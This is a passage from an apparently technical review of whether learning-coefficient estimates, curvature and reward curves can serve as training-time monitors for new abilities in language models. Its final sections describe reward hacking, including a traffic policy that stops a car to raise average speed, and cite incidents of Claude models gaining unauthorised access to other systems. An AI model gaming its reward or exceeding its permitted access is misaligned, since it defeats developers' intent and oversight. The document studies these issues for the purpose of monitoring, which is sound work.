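A component's curve may also rise for reasons unrelated to its own weights. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models by combining weights from neighbouring checkpoints to see which weights caused the Fisher trace to change. On average, a component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change. Late in training the traces rose throughout the model, mostly because of changes in what earlier layers fed into each component. Changes in the components' own weights alone would have lowered the traces slightly.

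The estimates can also miss the importance of redundant components. The eight attention heads in the first layer do overlapping work, so removing one has little effect but removing all eight has a large effect. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). If an ability is spread over several components that can substitute for one another, single-component curves may not show how much the model depends on it.

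Ji and colleagues also compared components with each other at the final checkpoint, this time estimating the LLC with a slower sampler that can reject bad moves. Removing components with higher estimates tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and it was slightly negative for attention heads alone.

The fall is only limited evidence against the estimates, because the natural text had just 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. It still matters, because a monitor for a frontier model would run on natural text. The study also covers only one model and one task, and nobody has published a comparable test on a larger model.

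### The compressibility check

The best evidence on the other side comes from Urdshals and colleagues, who looked for something measurable that ought to follow the LLC in models whose true LLC nobody knows. They chose compressibility. Suppose someone rounds every weight to a grid of allowed values. If the region of good settings around the checkpoint is roomy, a coarse grid will still have a point inside it. If the region is cramped, the grid has to be fine. Their argument gives the number of bits needed per parameter as approximately

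$$b^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\epsilon$ the increase in loss they are willing to accept. A model with a larger LLC should need more bits.

For Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. Over much of training, the number of grid values rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, and the fitted lines accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation. The pattern held for other tolerances and mostly held when they compressed the weight matrices by factorising them instead, except that the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training. When they added random noise to each weight in proportion to its size, models with higher estimated LLCs generally tolerated less noise.

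This is a success, because an estimator that returned only noise could not have produced such lines in model after model. Urdshals and colleagues obtained them with the fast, short chains that seem least reliable in theory. They present the result as an independent check that the estimates carry meaningful information about complexity.

The LLC and compressibility both rise with training, and this shared trend could have produced the linear fits between them. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives curves like those against the LLC, as one would expect when the LLC rises steadily. The fits also leave out some checkpoints, and the study doesn't compare the LLC with other predictors, such as the loss or a measure of curvature. In Ji and colleagues' study, controlling for loss, weight size and training step cut the median correlation between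 the levels of Fisher trace and causal effect from 0.59 to 0.15.

Ji and colleagues also found that an LLC curve can rise simply because the loss falls. In their loosely localized sweep, the draws damaged the model so badly that their loss was roughly the same at every checkpoint. The estimate depends on the draws' loss minus the checkpoint's loss, so across all 154 checkpoints the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. The effect was much weaker after step 2,000, where the compressibility study begins, so it probably doesn't explain the straight lines. But it does show that a smooth, plausible LLC curve may add little to the loss curve the developer already has.

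The absolute values are clearly wrong. With an LLC of 500, a typical size for these estimates, and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula implies that 500 bits would be enough for all 6.9 billion parameters together. In practice, almost all the bits must come from constants that the formula leaves out. The experiments support only a trend. Rounding the weights and sampling nearby settings both disturb a network slightly and measure how much the loss increases, so their results can agree even if neither reveals the exponent in Watanabe's theorem.

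That may be enough for tracking how robust a whole model is to small disturbances over tens of thousands of steps. A milestone monitor needs to detect a change over a much shorter stretch, often in a small part of the network, and the compressibility study doesn't test this. One of its side results is discouraging, because the estimated LLC rose smoothly with training in all the Pythia models above 70 million parameters. The plateau rule finds no plateaus on such a curve, at least at the checkpoint spacing Urdshals and colleagues used.

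### What the LLC adds to ordinary curvature

The usual argument for preferring the LLC to curvature measures is that it does not depend on how the network is parameterized. For example, in a network with two weights and the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$, the settings $u=v=1$ and $u=10$, $v=0.1$ compute the same function, but the curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. The LLC is 1/2 at both. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* makes this argument in general terms and notes that fixes to curvature measures have mostly achieved only limited kinds of invariance.

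The estimate lacks this property because the spring measures distance in the raw weights. The soft-count formula gives the two settings estimates of 0.08 and 0.45 when $n\beta/\gamma=0.1$, but 0.50 for both when $n\beta/\gamma=1{,}000$, because the count is then complete. In Pythia-1B the count never completes, because there are always more weak directions that are only partly counted, so the choice of units still matters. When Ji and colleagues let every weight vary by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the typical size of its matrix, the final-checkpoint correlation with causal effect rose from 0.64 to 0.86 on synthetic brackets and from 0.16 to 0.56 on natural text. This also changed the scale of the disturbance, so they cannot attribute the gain to units alone, and the theory does not determine which version is right.

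A second argument for the LLC is that it revealed stage boundaries in the small regression transformer that the Hessian measures missed. The soft-count formula suggests why. No direction can add more than 1/2 to the count, so a few very steep directions cannot hide changes among the many weakly curved ones, which is an advantage over the trace. But in the region where Pythia-1B keeps its predictions, the count still depends only on the curvatures. Ji and colleagues estimated that everything beyond the parabola contributed about 0.03 per cent of the typical estimate at the highest setting they sampled directly. At the tighter setting they used for the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

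The theory's distinctive claim is about features of the loss that curvature doesn't capture, such as directions where the loss rises only as a fourth power. These features could matter more in small networks, where parts of the model sometimes collapse towards zero, than in Pythia-1B. Ji and colleagues looked for a signal of this kind in Pythia-1B in two ways.

The first was the loosely localized sampler, whose draws go far outside the parabola. Unlike any measurement inside the preserved region, its estimates followed the model's growing internal record of how far back the last open bracket was, with a median correlation of 0.46 after the usual adjustments. Between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates shared the slow trend but did not show when the record improved.

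The second was to change the strength of two components at once and measure the part of the response that neither produces alone. For pairs of circuit components, this correlated with the extra damage from removing both, beyond what curvature predicts. The median correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh batches of strings, compared with 0.05 for matched pairs. The correlation is weak but repeatable, and single-component LLC curves don't include this measurement.

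## How changes in training can mimic or hide a milestone

An LLC curve should bend when a model learns something new, but even with a perfect sampler it can also bend when the developer changes how the model trains. Hoogland and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training their small language model on one source of text at a constant learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. Developers of large models make such changes several times during a run.

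### What developers change during a run

Some changes in training are gradual. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe used to train Meta's Llama 3 and two openly documented model families, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The recipe uses the AdamW optimiser, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). After a short warm-up, the learning rate falls along half a cosine wave for the rest of the run, reaching half its peak midway through.

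Other changes are abrupt. Developers pretrained OLMo-2-1B on 4 trillion tokens, and Watts and colleagues then mid-trained it on 50 billion more. Mid-training is a short phase in which developers usually switch to a more selective mix of data. If 1,000 checkpoints were spaced evenly across this training, mid-training would cover only about the last dozen. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follow, with new data and a new loss.

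| Change | How it could look like a milestone | How it could hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate falls | Curvature rises, and the estimate rises with it | Steady drift leaves no flat spots for the plateau rule |
| Batch size grows | Less noise in training lets curvature rise | The rise swamps a small real change |
| Data mixture changes | The estimate jumps because it describes different text | A fall due to the new mixture cancels a rise due to a new ability |
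| Context length grows | Predictions late in long texts constrain more parameters | Averaging over more tokens dilutes the effect of a narrow skill |
| Weight decay strengthens | Smaller weights make the loss steeper per unit of distance | Parts of the network shrink to zero while others learn |
| Fine-tuning begins | The loss covers a narrower kind of text, often only the answers | On pretraining text, the model is no longer near a minimum, which lowers the estimate |
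| Reinforcement learning begins | The model's own attempts become the data, so the data keep shifting | Less varied attempts constrain fewer parameters as the model improves |

Most of these entries are inferences from how the estimator works. Researchers have studied the effect of the learning rate on curvature much more closely than the other effects.

### How the learning rate limits curvature

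If the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature $h$, each plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the parameter's distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $h$ is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the parameter crosses the minimum at each step and lands a little closer to it. If $h$ is 21, the factor is −1.1 and the parameter lands farther away each time. Training on the parabola is therefore stable only while the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. Halving the learning rate raises the limit to 40.

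Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that training usually reaches this limit. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that when a network trains on its whole dataset at a fixed learning rate, the largest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there. The loss jitters from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a proof that, close to the limit, the loss's departures from a parabola push the parameters back towards flatter regions, which helps explain why the curvature stops there.

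A lower learning rate raises this ceiling, but the curvature doesn't always rise with it. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature rises only if it would settle above its starting level and the effective learning rate leaves room for the rise.

Cai and colleagues looked for the effect in the pretraining of language models with up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its parabolic approximation, removed the directions that curve downwards, and simulated further training at different learning rates. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the actual rate was close to the highest stable one. They found this in many runs, but not when the batches were small or the learning rate was low enough, for example after decay.

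Under a cosine schedule, ignoring the warm-up and any floor on the rate, the ceiling on curvature is twice its original height by the middle of the run, almost seven times after three quarters, and forty times after nine tenths. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that the curvature eventually stops rising as fast as the ceiling. A monitor therefore can't use the schedule to calculate how much the curvature has risen and subtract it.

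*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains that with small batches, the curvature of the full loss settles below $2/\eta$, while the curvature measured on individual batches, along the direction of each batch's gradient, reaches $2/\eta$. Increasing the batch size partway through a run may therefore let the full-loss curvature rise, as lowering the learning rate would.

Changing the optimiser doesn't remove the problem. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified form of Muon, an increasingly common optimiser, in language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. A generalised measure of curvature levelled off in these models too. When they raised the learning rate at saved checkpoints of two smaller models, the loss could rise at first and still end up lower once the planned schedule had finished. During a live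 run, that initial rise could look as if the model had lost an ability.

### What this does to an LLC estimate

Under the soft-count formula, 1,000 directions in which the data pull as hard as the spring ($s=1$) contribute 250 to the estimate. If the developer then lowers the learning rate and the curvature in all of these directions doubles, $s$ becomes 2 and they contribute 333. Their contribution has risen by a third, although the model has learned nothing. Once the curvature settles, the estimate flattens out. The plateau rule would mark milestones at the start and end of the rise and treat the period between them as a developmental stage.

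The same effect can hide a real change. Suppose a new circuit tightly constrains 60 parameters, which adds 30 to the estimate. If the developer raises the learning rate at the same time and the curvature of the 1,000 directions falls by 21 per cent, their contribution drops from 250 to 220 and the total stays the same.

This argument has a gap, because the edge of stability limits curvature in the steepest directions, which hardly affect the soft count. Doubling the curvature of a direction with $s=100$ raises its contribution only from 0.495 to 0.498. The learning rate changes the estimate much only if the moderately curved directions also become steeper when the steepest ones do.

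The study by Watts and colleagues gives some reason to think that the effect extends beyond the steepest directions. They trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with different optimisers and schedules, then measured how much of their pretraining the models forgot during fine-tuning. Models trained at a higher peak learning rate forgot less, even though a moderate rate gave the best pretraining loss. Models trained with SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, forgot less too, even compared with AdamW models of equal pretraining loss. The SAM models also tolerated random noise in their weights better.

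An LLC estimate is a similar test, so differences in training could give two models with the same loss quite different estimates, though Watts and colleagues didn't estimate LLCs. Using SAM only late in OLMo-2-1B's training, for the 50 billion tokens of mid-training (about 1 per cent of the run), reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on a set of maths problems by 31 per cent. It also reduced the damage from rounding the weights to four bits by 40 per cent.

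All of a model's components train under the same schedule, so the schedule is one possible cause of the trend that Pythia-1B's components shared.

### A different dataset gives a different LLC

The LLC depends on the data as well as the weights, so changing the data changes the LLC even if the weights stay the same.

If 1,000 directions matter only for computer code, raising the share of code in the training mix from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the curvature in those directions. If $s$ was 0.5 before, their contribution to the estimated LLC rises from 167 to 250. Their contribution to the true LLC stays at 500, because the data constrain all 1,000 directions in both mixtures.

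Ji and colleagues prove a general version of this for their KL-based loss. If the new data change only the proportions of the examples, within fixed bounds, the exact coefficient stays the same but the estimate can differ. If the developer adds or removes whole kinds of example, the exact coefficient can change too.

The training data changes at the start of mid-training, so a monitor that samples from the current training data would show a step there whether or not the model had gained anything. A change in how developers compute the loss can have a similar effect. In one of Ji and colleagues' experiments, the loss counted only closing brackets but was averaged over all tokens, so its scale depended on how many closing brackets were in the batch. The same problem arises in fine-tuning when developers compute the loss only on the model's answers, not the prompts.

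### The units in which researchers measure weights

In some layers, a later normalisation step cancels the effect of the weights' overall size. Halving all the weights in such a layer leaves the predictions unchanged, but the same absolute movement is twice as large relative to the weights, so the curvature quadruples. If 1,000 directions start at $s=1$, their contribution rises from 250 to 400. Stronger weight decay could produce the same rise slowly, over thousands of steps.

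Researchers can correct for it by measuring every movement relative to the typical size of the weights. They then have to decide whether to use the typical size at the current checkpoint or at one fixed checkpoint. Ji and colleagues tried both for seven components of Pythia-1B. These are the Fisher traces for the feed-forward block in the third layer, which is part of the bracket circuit:

| Training step | 0 | 512 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 143,000 |
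|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by weights at the final checkpoint | 2.80 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Scaled by weights at the current checkpoint | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The trace falls more than fivefold over the run in the first row and rises fourfold in the second. The lowest of the six values comes at step 8,000 in one row and step 2,000 in the other, so a rule that looks for turning points would place the milestone at different steps. Across the seven components, the median rank correlation between the two versions of the trajectory was only 0.60.

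Ji and colleagues mainly used the fixed scale because, on that scale, a given movement is the same change in the weights throughout training. The other choice is also reasonable, since a movement of 0.01 disturbs a small weight more than a large one.

### Fixed probes, repeated runs and controls

The simplest precaution is to estimate the LLC on the same probe dataset at every checkpoint, whatever the model is training on. Ji and colleagues did this with 128 bracket strings. When they repeated the measurement for 33 components on a fresh batch, the Fisher trace trajectories were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.997). So the choice of strings hardly matters if they come from the same source.

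A fixed probe can't reveal an ability that its text doesn't exercise, and a fine-tuned model may no longer be at a minimum of the loss on pretraining text. A monitor could use several probes, such as prose, code and dialogue, and compare their curves. A lower learning rate would probably move all the curves, while a new coding skill might move only one. But a new general ability should also move all of them, so this comparison couldn't distinguish it from a change in learning rate.

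Comparing estimates at several sampler settings might help when the curvature itself changes, whereas keeping the settings fixed does not. For example, an estimate could rise from 250 to 333 because the curvature doubled in the same 1,000 directions or because the model acquired 167 firmly pinned new ones. If the monitor makes $n\beta/\gamma$, the ratio that controls $s$, 100 times larger, the estimate becomes about 498 in the first case and about 578 in the second. This test would be hard to apply to Pythia-1B because its curvatures have no gap.

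Runs that differ only in their seed share a learning-rate schedule, so if a fall in the learning rate creates a false milestone, it will probably do so in every run. The agreement between Hoogland and colleagues' seeds makes it unlikely that their boundaries were accidents of initialisation or noise, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the schedule.

To test whether a change in the learning rate or data mixture has mimicked or hidden a milestone, a developer needs a control run without the change. Watts and colleagues could afford more than 80 pretraining runs because their models were small. For a frontier model, a full control run would double the cost of training. It would be cheaper to go back to the checkpoint before a suspected milestone and train a branch without the change. If each branch repeats 2 per cent of the run, checking ten milestones adds 20 per cent to the cost.

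Developers could also run the same training schedule on a small model first, note where its LLC curve bends, and discount bends at the same points in the large run. This would fail if the schedule affects small and large models differently. It would also discount bends that reflect real new abilities if they coincide with a planned change, such as the introduction of new data, which is one of the most likely causes of new abilities.

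### Changing the data to test a prediction

The strongest remedy is to use the internal measurement to predict how a particular change in training will affect the model, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) develops a way to do this by changing how much each piece of training data counts.

With susceptibilities collected in a matrix $\chi$, a small change $dh$ in the weighting of the data should shift the model's internal quantities by

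$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Patterning does this in reverse. The researchers choose the shift $d\mu$ they want, then use a standard matrix operation to find the smallest reweighting that should produce it.

Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit, in the three-million-parameter design that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They used the susceptibilities to identify tokens that continue a sequence from earlier in the text. They predicted that giving these tokens more weight would make the circuit form sooner, and that giving them less would delay or prevent it. They trained four models at each of four weights for the most strongly marked tokens: zero, normal, double and quadruple.

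As predicted, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form with zero weight. With double or quadruple weight they formed earlier and became stronger, and the quadruple-weight models often had three, while normal models had one or two. Wang and Murfet tracked the heads with scores that detect their behaviour directly, so the result doesn't depend on an LLC curve, but it also doesn't show that an LLC plateau would have moved with the circuit. The intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, since removing the tokens also changed how the models responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

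The prediction was fairly safe, because anyone who knew about induction heads could have guessed that a model needs repeated sequences to form them. The second experiment, a harder test, used transformers that learn to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned.

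Because the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, Wang and Murfet tried to raise the LLC of one solution at a time. They used susceptibilities to find training strings that were "hard" for each rule, generated more strings like them and added these to the data. Before retraining, they estimated the LLCs of 15 finished models on the original data and both new datasets.

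| Strings added | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on the missing strings after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.310 |
| Correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses | Nesting solution rises | Nesting solution rose, counting solution barely moved | 0.004 |
| Counts differ by two | Counting solution rises | Both fell, the nesting solution much more | 0.497 |

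On the missing strings, a model that checks the nesting scores close to 1 and one that compares counts scores close to 0. Each row summarises 100 retrained models. With the first kind of string, all 100 learned to count, as predicted. With the second kind, more models learned nesting, also as predicted, but the LLC moved in the wrong direction, although the gap between the two solutions still shifted in favour of nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes very small changes.

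These LLC changes also show the problem with changing datasets, since the weights of the 15 models stayed the same and only the data differed.

The retraining results support the theoretical claim that the LLC influences which solution a network learns, but there may be a simpler explanation. Training on strings that are nested except for two extra parentheses gives a model a lot of practice at counting precisely, which could favour the counting rule even if the LLC had no influence.

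### Patterning a nine-billion-parameter model

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied patterning to their nine-billion-parameter reward model, which they had built on Google's Gemma 2. Reward models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The RM-Bench benchmark tests for this with an easy set, where the better answer is longer or more formatted, and a hard set, where the reverse is true. The researchers calculated a weight for each training comparison, aiming to raise the loss on the easy set and lower it on the hard set. They retrained the model on the reweighted data with five seeds.

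The method was meant to change both losses, and accuracy moved as intended, rising from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard set and falling from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy set. The overall score hardly changed. A control that reweighted the data only by answer length overshot the target and hurt performance on a separate benchmark much more, so the method did more than penalise length.

Accuracy also fell unexpectedly, by 44 points, on the easy set of prompts that a model ought to answer but might wrongly refuse. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected 2,112 training comparisons in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. When the researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank to 13 points, and the improvement on the hard set remained. This second successful intervention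 is perhaps more useful for monitoring than the first, because the researchers started from an unexpected change and traced most of it to particular data.

The main result is weaker as a test of the theory. The researchers chose the target and strength of the reweighting after trying several and seeing the results on the same benchmark they report. The reweighting was also far too strong for the theory's assumption that changes are small. They say the theory supplied the direction of the change, but that the reweighting's success at this strength is an empirical finding.

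Neither study tested a milestone that a monitor had flagged. Such a test could train two branches from the checkpoint before the milestone. One would reweight the data that the susceptibilities link to the change, and the other would keep the data the same but change when the learning rate drops. If the milestone moves with the learning-rate drop but is unaffected by the reweighting, it is probably an artefact of the learning-rate schedule.

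Measuring the susceptibilities would take the most compute. For the induction experiment, it took about 500 times as much as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the compute for training grows roughly with the square of model size, while the compute for measuring one checkpoint on a fixed sample grows only in proportion to model size. But reweighting a whole dataset means measuring every token in it, and larger models train on more tokens. To avoid this, they propose training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

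## Whether reward can serve as the signal

Susceptibilities and LLC estimates both require a sampler, which uses extra compute. In reinforcement learning, developers already have a measure that requires no extra compute. The algorithm needs a reward for every attempt, so the training software logs the average reward at each update, and a sudden rise in that average might mark a milestone.

Reward is also easier to interpret than the LLC. If the share of coding tasks a model passes rises from 20 to 60 per cent within a few updates, the developer knows which tasks to look at. The developer can't tell that from a rise in the LLC from 400 to 430.

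Reward is a limited signal because a model can reach the same score in different ways. It may solve a coding task or find a way to pass the tests without solving it. An internal measure would be worth the compute if it could distinguish these cases or if it changed before the reward did.

### The free energy formula with regret in place of loss

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues worked out a theory for this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which they published in January 2026 and revised in November. They begin with the regret of a single attempt $\tau$:

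$$g(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - r(\tau)$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward the attempt earned, and $V^*(s_0)$ is the best average reward any policy could earn from the same starting point $s_0$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the network's parameters $w$ determine its policy. The regret $G(w)$ is the average of $g$ over the attempts a network with those parameters would make.

The original formula describes a Bayesian learner, which needs a probability for each observation, and a reward isn't a probability. Elliott and colleagues borrow a rule from control theory under which probability decreases exponentially as reward decreases. After $n$ attempts, the weight on a setting $w$ is its prior weight multiplied by $e^{-nG_n(w)}$, where $G_n(w)$ is the regret estimated from those attempts.

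They also have to correct for earlier versions of the model having produced most of the attempts. They count an attempt double if the setting $w$ would produce it twice as often as the setting that did. This makes the estimate right on average, whichever settings the attempts came from.

With these changes, they prove that

$$F \approx n\,G + \lambda \log n$$

where $G$ is the regret at the bottom of a region and $\lambda$ is now the LLC of the regret landscape. The switch from a simple policy to a complex one then works as it does for loss, with the difference in regret taking the place of the difference in loss.

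The proof's main condition is that no attempt can earn more than the best average reward from its starting point. This holds if the environment responds predictably and the network can represent a perfect policy. A coding task with a fixed set of tests responds predictably, but a game of chance doesn't. If the best policy wins half the time and a win earns 1, the best average is 0.5, so a winning attempt has a regret of −0.5. Nobody can check whether a large language model could represent a perfect policy for all its training tasks.

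When training is stuck at a suboptimal policy, the proof also requires a limit on how much the regret estimates vary near that policy. This condition holds automatically at an optimal policy, but elsewhere researchers have to verify it case by case. This matters for monitoring because every plateau before the last one is suboptimal.

Finally, the network's output must depend very smoothly on its parameters, which rules out the common ReLU unit because its response has a sharp corner. The paper's experiment uses a ReLU network, so it tests whether the prediction holds where the theorem does not strictly apply.

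### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse and the cheese can be on any two different squares, which gives 121 × 120 = 14,520 possible states. The reward shrinks with every move. With a discount rate $\gamma$ of 0.98, reaching the cheese in 10 moves earns 0.83, and in 20 moves 0.68.

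The cheese appeared on a random square in a share $\alpha$ of the games, and in the top-left corner in the rest. The network could therefore do fairly well by always heading for the corner, but it could do best only by looking for the cheese. With so few states, the researchers could calculate the regret of every policy exactly. They named the policies that the network passed through:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate |
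|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2a | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner | – |
| 2b | Takes a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The estimates come from 25 networks with different random seeds, all trained with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\gamma=0.98$. A typical run stayed in phase 1 for a long time, moved quickly to phase 2b, stayed there, and then moved quickly to phase 3. At each move, regret fell sharply and the LLC estimate rose, the same opposing staircases that Chen and colleagues had found in their autoencoder. The learning rate was constant, so learning-rate changes cannot have caused the steps.

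The estimates vary a good deal between networks. The standard deviation is 47 in phase 2b and 85 in phase 3, so an LLC of 200 alone would not be enough to identify a network's phase.

In a wider sweep, the researchers trained 14 or 15 networks at each of 12 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The phases were not a fixed sequence. At the highest discount rate and the two highest values of $\alpha$, the networks skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. When they did pass through phase 2b, a simple formula predicted the timing to within about 9 per cent:

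$$\text{updates before phase 2b} \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, this gives about 670 updates for a discount rate of 0.97 and 1,670 for 0.99. The smaller number for 0.97 makes sense because a lower discount rate penalises wasted moves more heavily, and phase 1 wastes many moves. The effect of $\alpha$ is harder to reconcile with the theory. Elliott and colleagues expected a higher $\alpha$ to increase the incentive to leave phase 1, but according to the fitted formula, the networks left it later.

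The free energy formula does worse on absolute timing. The LLC rises by 98 between phase 1 and phase 2b. If regret falls by 0.1, the free energy formula predicts the switch at about 8,900 attempts. Each update used 9,600 parallel games, so the switch should have come during the first update. According to the fitted formula, it came after about 990 updates.

One reason not to expect a match is that the scale of a reward is arbitrary, whereas pretraining loss has natural units. If the reward for the cheese had been 10 instead of 1, the difference in regret would have been ten times larger and the formula would have predicted a much earlier switch, even though the game was the same. The experiment supports the predicted order, from simple policies to complex ones, but gives no way to predict when a milestone will occur.

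### What the LLC showed that reward did not

Reward was the better signal for these two milestones. The best achievable reward was fixed throughout each run, so every fall in regret was an equal rise in reward, and a plot of average reward would have shown both transitions. Training a network took about 3 hours on one graphics card, while estimating its LLC took 5 hours per checkpoint on a newer card, or 90 hours for the 18 checkpoints the researchers measured in each network.

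The researchers checked whether the LLC was just a rescaled copy of the regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three phases, the relationship between their averages was clearly nonlinear. This is a weak test, because the LLC could be a nonlinear function of the regret alone and still pass.

A better test used only games with the cheese in the top-left corner. In those games, phases 2b and 3 both earn the maximum reward because going to the corner also means reaching the cheese, so the reward can't show the transition between them. The LLC estimated on these games still often spiked or changed slope at the transition. The network was reorganising in a way that also affected how tightly the corner games constrained its parameters.

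This is the study's most promising result for monitoring, because it resembles a situation that worries safety researchers, in which a model does perfectly on every task the developer checks while its behaviour changes on tasks nobody checks. But the estimates on corner games were much noisier than those on the full mix, both within a run and between seeds, and the researchers left better sampler settings for later work. They also knew where in training to look, because the full mix of games showed exactly when the policy changed.

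In every run, the LLC also drifted down during phase 3, which the reward did not reveal because the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network moving to a simpler representation of the same policy, much as the small regression transformer became simpler late in training.

The estimate may instead fall for a more mundane reason. A network chooses each move by turning scores into probabilities, and as training continues it can become more certain of moves it already makes. A small disturbance to the parameters then changes fewer decisions, so the regret rises less and the estimate falls. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, the plateau rule would mark a milestone at the top of the curve, but an evaluator who tested the mouse before and after it would find no difference in behaviour.

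### Why reward curves are harder to read in frontier training

Moving from the gridworld to reinforcement learning for a language model affects reward and the LLC differently. The exact regret is not available for a language model, so a monitor has to use the average reward of a sample of attempts. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, that average has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it will move between updates by chance alone.

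The tasks are also mixed together. Suppose 1 per cent of them need a particular skill, and the model's success on them jumps from 10 to 60 per cent. The overall success rate rises by only half a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The developer can fix this by logging success separately for each kind of task. Over 20 updates, the rare tasks provide 200 attempts, enough to make a 50-point jump obvious. This needs no theory and very little compute, but someone must first sort the tasks into useful kinds.

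The best achievable reward is unknown, but researchers don't need it to detect jumps. On a fixed set of tasks it is constant, so a jump in reward is an equal drop in regret. It does matter for judging whether a plateau is the end of learning or a stage before another jump. In the gridworld, a researcher could see that regret had room to fall in phase 2b. In a frontier run, the same flat curve could mean that the model has finished learning or that it is stuck.

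Replacing the tasks causes more trouble. If a model solves 90 per cent of one half of its tasks and 30 per cent of the other half, its average is 60. If the developer then replaces the easy half with new tasks that the model solves 10 per cent of the time, the average drops to 20, even though the model hasn't changed. Developers make such changes. In its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that it was fixing and removing training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also wrote that reducing such behaviour in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.

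An LLC estimate would have the same problems, and it takes more computation in reinforcement learning. As the sampler changes the parameters, it has to generate new attempts from the changed model to measure the lost reward. The gridworld settings used 5 chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 games per step, or 144 million games for one estimate. If each game were a 1,000-token answer from a language model, that would be 144 billion tokens, compared with 52 million for an estimate in the pretraining illustration. Researchers would have to use far fewer attempts, and Elliott and colleagues found that the sampler's estimates of regret were already noisier than its estimates of loss in supervised learning.

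### When a rising reward is bad news

A rise in reward can mean that the model got better at the task or that it found a flaw in the grader. Researchers call the second case reward hacking, and they distinguish the proxy reward, which is used in training, from the true reward, which measures what the developer wanted.

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then trained policies of different sizes on each. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as policies became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

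In one traffic simulation, the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the designers wanted short journeys. Small policies merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped the merging car altogether. This let the cars already on the highway go faster, and because they outnumbered the stopped car, average speed rose even though the stranded passengers' journeys got much longer.

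The four abrupt shifts in this study were between policies of different sizes, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of sudden changes during training. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training in one experiment, on the Atari game. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell with further training. At an abrupt shift, the proxy reward also jumped, but upward. A monitor would have flagged the change, but the curve would not have shown that it was a failure.

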